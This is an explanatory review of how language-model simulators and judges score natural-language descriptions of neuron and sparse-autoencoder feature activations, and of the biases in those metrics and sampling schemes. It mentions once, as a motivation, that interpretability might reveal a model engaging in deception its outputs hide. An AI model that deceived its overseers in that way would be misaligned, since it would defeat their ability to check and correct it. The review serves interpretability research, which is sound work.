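# Biases of language-model simulators and judges when scoring descriptions of activations

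## How descriptions of activations are written and scored

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside another. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations contain what the model has computed about the text so far, but a person looking at them sees only numbers. Much of the interest in interpreting them comes from safety research. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that examining a model's internals might reveal whether it relies on biased heuristics or engages in deception, which its outputs may not show.

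To find out what one unit of a model responds to, a person can collect the texts on which that unit is most active and look for what they share. This is slow, and even GPT-2 XL, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, has 307,200 neurons. Researchers therefore have a second language model, the explainer, read the same texts and write a description. There are also too many descriptions for people to check, so a language model usually checks them too, and its output becomes a score. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, propose using this score to filter out bad descriptions, tune the pipeline, train better explainers, and tell whether the units were worth describing.

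### Neurons and features

A neuron is a single unit whose activation on each token is one number. Neurons turned out to be awkward things to describe, because most of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual way round this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a very long list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In slightly simplified notation, their SAE approximates an activation $x$ by

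$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W_i$$

where each $W_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises large values of $f_i$, which pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. Each entry $i$ is a feature, and it "fires" on a token when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token.

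Descriptions of neurons and features can be scored in much the same way, because each neuron or feature gives one number per token. A description is a claim about when that number is high.

### The pipeline of Bills and colleagues

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern that later work follows or reacts against. They described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer, in four steps:

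1. Run many short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and record each neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts on which a neuron was most active, as a list of tokens with the activation beside each, and ask for a short description.
3. Give GPT-4 the description and some fresh excerpts, this time without activations, and have it predict the activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. In this role GPT-4 is a simulator.
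4. Correlate the predicted activations with the real ones.

Accounts differ slightly on the number of excerpts used and how many the explainer receives. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, with the top five going to the explainer. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, reports 50,000 excerpts, with the top twenty going to the explainer.

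The correlation is Pearson's. If $s_t$ is the simulated activation on token $t$, $a_t$ the real one, and $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{a}$ their averages, the score is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the simulated values rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. The formula subtracts each set's average and divides by its spread, so predicting the right pattern on the wrong scale doesn't lower the score.

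Most units are inactive on most text. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), but could simulate only 640 tokens per feature. A random sample of that size would probably contain no strong activations except for the most common features, so they used five strongly activating fragments and five random ones. Bills and colleagues also reported scores on such a mixture, known as top-and-random sampling. Paulo and colleagues say that oversampling strongly activating text introduces bias, and that people accept it because simulating on hundreds of texts per feature would cost too much.

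Bills and colleagues regarded ablation scoring as a better test than correlation. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated values while GPT-2 XL runs, measures how much the model's next-token predictions change, and compares that with the change when the neuron's average value is used instead. A score of 1 means the model behaves as it would with the original activations. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so they used correlation after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

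OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a score of at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report that the average in layer 10 was 0.147. When OpenAI searched that layer for directions that were easy to describe, instead of using individual neurons, the average rose to 0.718, but the search maximised the same score used to grade its results. Scores were also lower in deeper layers and in larger models.

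A low score may mean that the description is bad, or that no short phrase could capture what the neuron does. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, criticize the whole approach for this ambiguity. They add that the way a description is generated probably also affects the score, including how many examples the explainer gets, how they are marked, and how long the answer may be. Lee and colleagues had already found some evidence of this when they replaced the token-by-token list of activations with the plain excerpt followed by its most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average simulation score on the same neurons rose from 0.172 to 0.212, but with GPT-4 there was no significant difference.

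### A feature for "stop"

A standard example is a neuron from the original project that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) recall in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that a description covering every instance of "stop" still got a high score. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses a version in which the feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose three explainers label that feature. One writes the exact condition, one writes "the word stop", and one writes "common verbs in informal text".

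| Text | Feature fires? | Exact label | "the word stop" | "common verbs in informal text" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They won't stop calling | yes | yes | yes | probably |
| Please stop calling | no | no | yes | probably |
| The bus stop was empty | no | no | yes | probably not |
| Gonna grab lunch | no | no | no | probably |

The broad label covers every text on which the feature fires, so its recall is perfect. Its precision, the share of the texts it covers that activate the feature, is poor because "stop" also appears in many texts that don't activate it. A label can also be too narrow. The label "stop after don't" has perfect precision but lower recall, because it misses every "won't stop".

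The vague label has a different problem, which is that its predictions are unclear. Someone has to decide which verbs count as common and how informal a text must be, so two careful readers could fill in the table differently. A scoring model has to make the same decisions and can base them only on its own expectations.

An explainer that sees only activating texts can easily arrive at "the word stop", because every text contains the word and none shows that the feature does not activate on "bus stop". The choice of activating texts also affects the description. Paulo and colleagues found that explainers shown only the strongest activations wrote concise, specific descriptions that missed much of the feature's weaker activity, while texts sampled from the whole range could lead to descriptions too broad to be informative.

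### Scoring without simulation

Simulation is slow. Paulo and colleagues also estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about \$3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation, compared with \$588 for detection and \$676 for fuzzing, two tasks they propose instead. An SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so most of its variation is in whether it fires at all. They argue that a good description should therefore work as a classifier that separates texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

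In detection, the scorer gets the description and a few short, unmarked texts, and decides for each text whether the feature fires anywhere in it. The score is the scorer's accuracy. EleutherAI drew fifty activating texts per feature, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and twenty random texts on which the feature did not fire. A scorer that always answered yes would be right on 71% of these texts, so the group reported balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two kinds of text and gives that scorer 50%. Detection is still in regular use. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (November 2026) relies on it and presents its examples in much the same format that Paulo and colleagues introduced.

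Fuzzing tests a description on single tokens. The scorer gets the description and texts in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the right tokens are marked. For the "stop" feature, it might see "They won't stop calling" with "stop" marked, which is correct, or with "calling" marked, which is incorrect. In EleutherAI's set-up, all seventy texts activate the feature; fifty have the right tokens marked and twenty have randomly chosen inactive tokens marked. The score is again an accuracy. Fuzzing correlates with simulation more closely than the other scores do, as expected, since simulating a sparse feature mostly means finding the few tokens where it is not zero. A description that names the right token but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend running both.

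Descriptions can also be scored in less common ways. Surprisal scoring measures whether the description helps a language model predict activating texts more than non-activating ones. Embedding scoring turns the description and texts into vectors and checks whether the activating texts lie closer to the description. Intervention scoring tests the feature's effect on the model's output. It forces the feature on while the model writes, then measures how much the altered text raises the probability that a second model assigns to the description.

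In direct rating, a model judges how well a description fits without making predictions. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus a description and a text with the activating tokens highlighted, and asked how well the two matched. The scale ran from 0, if the feature was irrelevant to the text, to 3, if it cleanly identified the highlighted part, with partial matches in between. They collected roughly 1,000 ratings for each of four features, chosen because their meaning looked straightforward, and plotted the ratings against activation strength. Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, and weak ones matched less well.

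They call this quantity specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. The term can mislead, because for someone judging the description rather than the feature, this is recall. Precision corresponds to whether the feature fires on text that fits the description. They say they had more trouble measuring that, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. They rated only activating texts, so the label "the word stop" would presumably have earned a 3 nearly every time.

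Reconstruction scoring applies to a different object. The methods above grade a phrase about one feature across many texts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced, describes the whole activation at a single token, often in several paragraphs. One model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into text. Another, the reconstructor, sees only that text and has to produce the original list of numbers. The score is the fraction of variance explained,

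$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $h$ is the real activation, $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ the average activation over a large body of text. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The two models train together to raise this number, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the objective obliges the text to be readable, or to have any connection in meaning with the activation.

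Researchers can combine these methods. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* includes a condition that uses up to 200 tokens of the NLA's text as the description in the detection task, without an explainer. The NLA's text was written for a reconstructor, and the judge that scores it was never trained with the NLA.

A simulation score of 0.4 in one paper may not mean the same as 0.4 in another, because papers run the simulation differently. Bills and colleagues simulated with GPT-4, while Cunningham and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's public interface did not return the token probabilities they needed from GPT-4. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses Gemini Flash, which writes its predictions as a list of numbers.

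### Plausible descriptions and faithful ones

A description is plausible if readers find it believable, and faithful if it matches what the activation encodes. Anyone shown the texts that activate the feature most strongly would readily accept "the word stop" as a description, but they would be wrong about most of the places where the word occurs. Gao and colleagues call this an "illusion" of interpretability, and warn that it gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

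Researchers can test whether a description of a single neuron or feature is faithful. Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), treat a description as the claim that the neuron fires on every text that fits the description and on no others. They audited the top 0.6% of the GPT-2 XL neuron descriptions, by GPT-4's own assessment, and judged them "far from faithful".

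This test does not carry over neatly to a description of a whole activation, because there is no set of texts on which one particular activation should appear. Researchers can check an NLA's claims about the input against the input itself. But its more interesting claims are about what the model has inferred or intends, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check those against a known answer, because the model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. They look instead for indirect support, such as whether editing the description and reconstructing an activation from it changes the model's behaviour as expected.

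### Where bias enters

A score is biased, as the term is used here, when it depends on something other than how well the description fits the activation. Two descriptions that fit equally well should score the same, and a worse one should not beat a better one. This definition leaves open which texts the description should be tested on. "The word stop" fits the strongest activations perfectly, so a score computed on those alone would be accurate for them, but misleading if people take it to describe the feature in general.

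The scoring formula can introduce bias even if the scorer makes no mistakes. EleutherAI objects to simulation on these grounds, because a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation.

Bias in a score can come from the test items. The same formula gives different results on top activations, on random text and on a mixture, and the way a program assembles the items can also matter. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that delphi, the software library of Paulo and colleagues, used the same random seed to draw the explainer's examples and the scorer's. Ten of the fifty test examples for every feature had also been given to the explainer, so part of a description's score could come from texts it was written from.

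A score can also depend on which model does the scoring. Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scorers gave lower scores on detection and fuzzing, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70B. Such differences would matter little if they shifted every description's score by the same amount. They matter more if a model gives higher scores to descriptions of a particular length or style, or if it has the same associations as the explainer. In the original pipeline, GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and simulated activations from them. If it wrote "common verbs in informal text" to describe certain verbs, it might well predict activations on those same verbs when simulating, which would raise the score without making the description any clearer to anyone else.

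## What scoring formulas reward when the scorer makes no mistakes

A description that is too broad can get a near-perfect score even if the scorer always judges correctly whether a text fits it, without help from stray cues such as the position of a marked word. Whether this happens depends on which formula researchers choose to turn the scorer's answers into a score, and on which texts they choose to compute it.

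### Why "animal" ties with "pet"

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a neuron that fires on pets. The paper's examples come mostly from image models, but the mathematics depends only on how strongly the neuron fires on each input and whether each input fits the description. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three.

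| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap, usually called intersection over union or IoU, is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

A judge who sees only the pictures that activate the neuron can work out the recall column but no other. All three pictures show pets, which are also animals, so the two labels tie. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo would separate the labels, but the judge never sees them. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that asking people whether a description matches a neuron's most activating inputs, perhaps the most common way to check a description, amounts to measuring recall. Using more judges or more careful ones would not help.

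For yes-or-no predictions, every text falls into one of four groups. Let TP be the number of texts that fit the description and activate the feature, FP the number that fit it but don't activate the feature, FN the number that activate the feature but don't fit, and TN the number that do neither. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

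$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$$r = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. The last formula is the Pearson correlation from simulation scoring, applied to lists of ones and zeros.

Precision and balanced accuracy both fall as FP rises. Precision depends on FP as a share of the texts that fit the description, while balanced accuracy depends on FP as a share of the texts on which the feature is inactive. For a rare feature, the inactive texts are nearly all of the texts.

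### A label that covers twice as much as it should

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 texts. A broad label covers those 100 and 100 others, a very broad label covers the 100 and 900 others, and a narrow label covers 50 of the 100 and no others.

| | Exact | Broad | Very broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
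| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.955 | 0.75 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Half of the firings the broad label predicts don't happen, but its balanced accuracy is 0.995. For the very broad label, nine in ten predicted firings don't happen, and its balanced accuracy is 0.955. That is well above the score of the narrow label, which never predicts a firing that doesn't happen. Plain accuracy is no better, since it is 0.99 for both the broad label and a label that fits no text. The label that fits no text scores this high because the feature is inactive on 99% of texts.

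The broadest possible label, one that fits all 10,000 texts, gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing. But balanced accuracy doesn't detect labels that are too broad yet still fit few ordinary texts, such as "the word stop".

Correlation treats the broad and narrow labels almost identically, and there is a simple reason. When TN is far larger than the other three counts, it nearly cancels out of the formula, leaving

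$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

Halving the precision therefore lowers the correlation as much as halving the recall. On a rare feature, with texts drawn evenly, correlation does not inherently favor broad labels. Real activations also vary in strength, and the strongest contribute most to a correlation, so a label that misses only weak ones scores higher than this approximation suggests.

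Here, a false-positive rate of just 1% means that half of the predicted firings are false. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) shows the practical effect of false positives in an experiment that replaced features inside a model with activations that a second model predicted from their descriptions. Without a correction to the distribution of predicted values, replacing even 20% of the features damaged the model's performance. The correction improved the results considerably, but they were still no better than setting the whole component's output to zero. The paper attributes this mainly to descriptions that were not specific enough and so produced many false positives.

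### What a sample of top and random texts leaves out

Scorers test a description on only a sample of the 10,000 texts. Suppose the sample is 25 of the strongest activating texts and 25 random ones, as in top-and-random sampling. The broad label is right about every top text, so it can be wrong only if the random texts include one of the 100 extra texts it covers. Each random text has a 1% chance of being one of those, so the chance that none appears is $0.99^{25}$, or about 78%. When none appears, the broad label makes no errors on the sample and ties with the exact one.

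An unlucky draw also lowers the correlation only slightly. If one false positive appears among 25 otherwise inactive random texts, the correlation is 0.96. The very broad label would typically get about two of the random texts wrong, for a correlation of roughly 0.92, compared with 0.30 on the full set of texts.

Detection has a similar weakness. With the twenty random non-activating texts in EleutherAI's original design, the broad label produces no errors in about 82% of draws. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 non-activating texts per feature for some comparisons, which lowers this to 36%, but the average balanced accuracy is 0.995 in both cases. A larger random sample makes the estimate steadier, but the average score still barely separates the two labels.

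In EleutherAI's version of fuzzing, every text activates the feature, so "the word stop" should do as well as the exact label.

When EleutherAI introduced the two methods, it acknowledged that both are biased towards recall and that random counterexamples give only a weak signal about precision. Paulo and colleagues explain that this is because most of the features they studied are active on less than 0.1% of the data. Random non-activating texts are therefore extremely varied, and any particular word is unlikely to occur in them.

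### Two tests of eighteen metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of example into a general check on metrics. They collected evaluation methods from 19 studies and showed that most scores can be computed from the same two lists, one of activations and one recording which inputs fit the description. They could then check a metric by changing only the second list.

The Missing Labels Test starts from the correct concept for a neuron and deletes half of its positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A sound metric should give a lower score in both cases. Each test measures how often the score drops by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

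The tests first used real neurons and linear probes in eight settings covering image and language models, then simulated neurons whose activation is exactly 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. The simulated neurons fired on anything from about half of all inputs to one in 10,000. A metric passed only if its score fell more than 90% of the time in every version.

Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. The results on real units for a selection of metrics were:

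| Metric | Score falls when half the labels are missing | Score falls when labels are doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |

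AUC is the chance that a random activating input gets a higher prediction than a random non-activating one. Inverse AUC swaps the roles of predictions and activations, and is the chance that a random input fitting the description activates the neuron more strongly than a random one that doesn't fit.

The two correlation rows use the same formula but sample inputs differently. The score reflected the extra labels almost every time when inputs were drawn uniformly, but in 60% of cases when 25 inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 were random.

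Most of the failures occur because the neurons fire rarely. On the simulated neurons, doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$, where $\gamma$ is the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. That is 0.056 for a neuron that fires on 10% of inputs, 0.005 at 1% and 0.0005 at 0.1%. Correlation under uniform sampling falls by at least 0.29 at every frequency tested. Under top-and-random sampling, the score registered the doubled labels in 93% of runs at a frequency of 10%, 23% at 1%, and under 3% at 0.1%. Typical SAE features fire on about 0.1% of inputs or fewer.

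If anything, the pass rates overstate how well some of the failing metrics do, because a metric passes if its score falls by any amount. At a frequency of 1%, balanced accuracy passes the simulated test with a drop of 0.005, which a real scorer's ordinary mistakes would easily obscure.

Random extra labels may imitate a broad description poorly, since "animal" adds other animals to "pet", not random pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this on an image classifier by replacing the random additions with the next broader category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They call the results essentially identical, and the same metrics do pass. But balanced accuracy went from detecting none of the broader labels to detecting 65%, and top-and-random correlation went from 47% to 70%. Real broader categories are often much more than twice the size of the original, which probably makes them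 easier to detect. The random test may therefore be harder for these two metrics than the realistic one, though they fail both.

A second experiment tested whether the metrics can pick out the right description. The researchers took units whose concept is known, mostly neurons in the final layer of a classifier, and scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept. They then measured how reliably each metric ranked the correct pairings highest, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking. Correlation had the highest average at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, the area under the precision-recall curve at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Recall got 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66.

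The order mostly agrees with the two tests, but some of the gaps are small. Precision and balanced accuracy both scored 0.80, barely behind F1, presumably because most wrong candidates have nothing to do with the neuron. Almost any metric gives "flamingo" a low score for a neuron that fires on dogs, but the same metric can still be poor at separating "dog" from "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues also caution that final-layer neurons may differ from the hidden units that people usually want to describe. They advise against cosine similarity despite its second place, because adding a constant of 1 to every activation in one model cut its result from 0.90 to 0.04 and left all the other metrics unchanged.

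### Metrics that favour narrow labels

Precision alone gives "dog", "cat" and "pet" the same score for the pet neuron. Inverse AUC and the mean activation difference tend to do the same. The mean activation difference is the neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the description minus its average on inputs that don't. If the label is "dog", every dog activates the neuron strongly. The cats count as inputs that don't fit, but their few high values barely raise the average because it also includes thousands of zeros.

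This matters most for units that respond to several unrelated things. A description that names only one of them is too narrow, and precision does not measure what the description leaves out.

Tests on generated text also tend to favor narrow descriptions. A model writes new texts from the description, and researchers check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, labelled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature, while texts written from a narrower label, about the Dart programming language and some of its core objects, activated it strongly. The example is meant to showcase the paper's own method, but the failure is easy to understand, since most writing about web development has nothing to do with Dart.

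The same test does little to penalize a label that is too narrow. If the description is "stop after don't", every generated text should activate the "stop" feature, and none will contain "won't". EleutherAI notes that even with a broader label, the writing model might produce only "don't" and never test "won't". Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the test counting only the generated texts as fitting the description. It counts all other texts as not fitting, though some do, so its list of fitting texts is always incomplete.

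### Is simulation scoring biased towards recall?

Gao and colleagues wrote that Bills and colleagues' scoring formula depends disproportionately on recall, and EleutherAI said the same of simulation in general.

The correlation for a simulator that marks every "stop" depends on the texts used for scoring. Suppose the feature fires only on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", which is one "stop" in four. On uniformly drawn text, a perfect simulator given the description "the word stop" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25, so its correlation would be only about 0.5. If top activations made up half the test set, the feature would fire on most occurrences of "stop", and the correlation would be close to 1.

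The bias therefore comes from top-and-random sampling, not from simulation or Pearson's formula. Much of the work on language models has used that sampling, so the criticism applies to many published simulation scores. Switching from simulation to detection does not necessarily fix the problem. Detection with random negatives has the same blind spot, and balanced accuracy makes it worse by counting false positives as a share of the huge number of texts on which the feature is inactive. Simulation scored on uniformly drawn text would be a stricter test than detection with random negatives, at least with a perfect simulator and enough text.

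### Sampling evenly, or correcting for uneven sampling

Testing a description on enough text is difficult. If a feature fires on 1% of texts, a random sample of 50 contains no activating text about 60% of the time, which makes both recall and correlation meaningless. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the more thorough approach of having three people label every image in the dataset would cost about \$600 for one neuron and one description.

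Their solution is importance sampling, which oversamples the informative inputs and then weights each one to undo the oversampling. An input that was ten times as likely to be sampled as it would be under a uniform draw counts for a tenth as much. Top-and-random sampling also oversamples informative inputs, but it doesn't reweight them.

Weighting alone would not make a small top-and-random sample reliable. In the example with 10,000 texts, the 25 random ones represent nearly the whole collection, so each counts for about 400. In 78% of draws, none of them is a false positive, and the estimated precision of the broad label is 1. Most other draws contain exactly one, which counts as 400 false positives when there are really 100, so the estimate is 0.2. These errors average out over many features, but the score of any single description is close to useless.

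The sample therefore also needs inputs that probably fit the description. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues use SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to make a first guess at which images fit, which takes little compute. They then favour images on which the guess and the neuron's activation are both high. This reached the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. A better way of combining several people's ratings gave a further fivefold saving, and the two methods together cut the cost of the planned study from \$108,000 to \$720. The work is on image models, but a text-matching model that needs little compute could presumably replace SigLIP for text.

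### Negatives that a broad label gets wrong

A more direct remedy is to look for hard negatives, which are texts that a broad description would wrongly include. For the "stop" feature, examples include "please stop calling" and "the bus stop was empty".

EleutherAI proposed finding negative examples through similar features, meaning those with nearby decoder directions (their fixed directions in the SAE). Such features often respond to similar texts, so a text that activates a neighbouring feature is a good candidate. EleutherAI's first version did not properly account for features that fire together, so a supposed negative may activate the original feature too. Its results were left in an appendix. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) instead search for non-activating sentences similar to the activating ones in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They report that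 this exposes biases in existing methods, whose descriptions tend to be too broad.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, argues that even an accurate description may not distinguish its feature from others. Among 722 features hand-labelled by experts, 82% shared their label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns". McCann proposes testing a description against the eight features whose firing overlaps most with the target feature's. For each of these neighbours, the judge sees pairs of texts, one that activates only the target and one that activates only the neighbour, and has to rate the first as the better fit to the description. A description that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With four pairs per neighbour, McCann estimates that the test takes roughly 32 times as much computation as a single detection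 score.

McCann has not run this test with a model as judge. The test may also be too strict in some cases, because large SAEs often split one concept among several features, and a short phrase may not be able to express the difference between two of them. A variant that takes less compute divides the detection score by the number of features sharing the label, but it is even cruder. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from two different models and 18 layers, so many of them could represent the same concept in different places and be correctly labelled each time.

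Hard negatives also change the meaning of a score. If 50 hard negatives all come from the 100 extra texts that the broad label covers, the label's balanced accuracy drops from 0.995 to 0.5. Neither figure measures how often the label is right on ordinary text, and the second depends almost entirely on how difficult the negatives are. Results from papers that choose hard negatives differently therefore can't be compared. Hard negatives also don't lower the score of a narrow label, because it rejects them all.

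It is sensible to report scores on random inactive texts separately from scores on similar ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each description on up to 50 activating texts and 50 random inactive ones, then separately on up to 50 texts where the feature is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction fires. It reports an AUC for each test. A large gap between the two suggests that the description identifies the right topic but misstates which texts within it activate the feature.

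### Separate measures for separate failures

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give up on a single number and report four, with a language model as evaluator.

- Clarity tests whether texts written from the description activate the feature more than random natural texts do.
- Responsiveness asks the same of natural texts. The evaluator rates each as not expressing the concept, partly expressing it or clearly expressing it, and the calculation drops the middle group.
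- Purity ranks those rated texts by activation and falls when texts without the concept come near the top.
- Faithfulness, in their usage, is about output: whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. If $a_c$ is the activation on a text with the concept and $a_n$ the activation on one without it, the score is

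$$G = \left|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\right|$$

which is 1 when the two groups separate completely and 0 when they overlap at random. It is inverse AUC on a different scale, so on its own it would favour narrow labels.

One of their examples, a feature for the idiom "under someone's belt" with the description "belt", shows why it helps to have several measures. Responsiveness and purity are both high, probably because most texts in the natural sample that mention a belt were included because the feature had fired on them, much as "stop" appears mainly in the top half of a top-and-random set. Clarity is low because texts written about belts seldom use the idiom.

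A comparison of two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 fits Gao and colleagues' warning about larger autoencoders. The clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell from 0.43 for the SAE with about 16,000 features to 0.29 for the one with 65,000, while responsiveness fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. The larger SAE's labels were still roughly on topic, but texts written from them activated the features less reliably. Puri and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE divides concepts more finely than the explainer can describe.

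The extra measures have drawbacks. The evaluator has to write texts and rate natural ones as well as steered output, and the researchers count it among the most expensive parts of the system. Dropping the partly matching texts removes the ratings on which models agree least. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept, but on only 45% of those it rated as partial matches. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also drops partial matches. But a vague label would cause the most disagreement on these borderline texts, so leaving them out may inflate its score.

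Puri and colleagues also state that simulation tends to favour broad, high-level descriptions, but their evidence for this is indirect. They took existing descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and selected the top 10% by simulation score. Compared with the whole sample, these had only marginally better clarity and responsiveness, and their purity was worse. A simulation score is clearly a poor guide to the other measures. But low purity means that the neuron fires strongly on texts outside the description, which can happen when the description is too narrow and names only one of the neuron's several meanings.

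## Scores reached without reading the description

A metric can grade a description only if the scorer answers by comparing it with the texts. But the way a program assembles a test set can also reveal the answers. If the correct examples in a fuzzing test nearly always have a mark in the same place, a scorer could do well by looking only at the marks, and it would do equally well with "the word stop", the exact label, or a label about farming.

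One way to check whether a score can be reached without reading the description is to replace the scorer with a fixed rule that uses neither the description nor the words of the text. Xupeng Chen calls this an explanation-free rule in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. The rule may use token positions, the marks on tokens, and which text each token belongs to. If it scores as high as a language model on the same items, the model's score alone is no evidence that the description is good.

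### A mark on the ninth token

Chen mainly uses fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small, covering 500 randomly chosen SAE features and 1,001 scoring runs. A feature typically has 25 short texts, of which 20 activate it and have their active tokens marked. The other five don't activate it and have random tokens marked. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B did all the scoring runs except one, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

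Neuronpedia cut these texts to 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of the activating examples. A rule that accepts the examples whose ninth token is marked and rejects the rest reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models averaged 0.838 on the same runs, with 0.864 for Gemini and 0.812 for Llama.

The stored runs include the texts, activations and verdicts but not the marks, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the scoring code. This is straightforward for activating texts, because the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the text's highest. For inactive texts, the code marks a set number of random tokens but resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same places in text after text. Those places almost never include the ninth token. Chen had to infer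 which version of the code Neuronpedia ran, so the exact places are uncertain.

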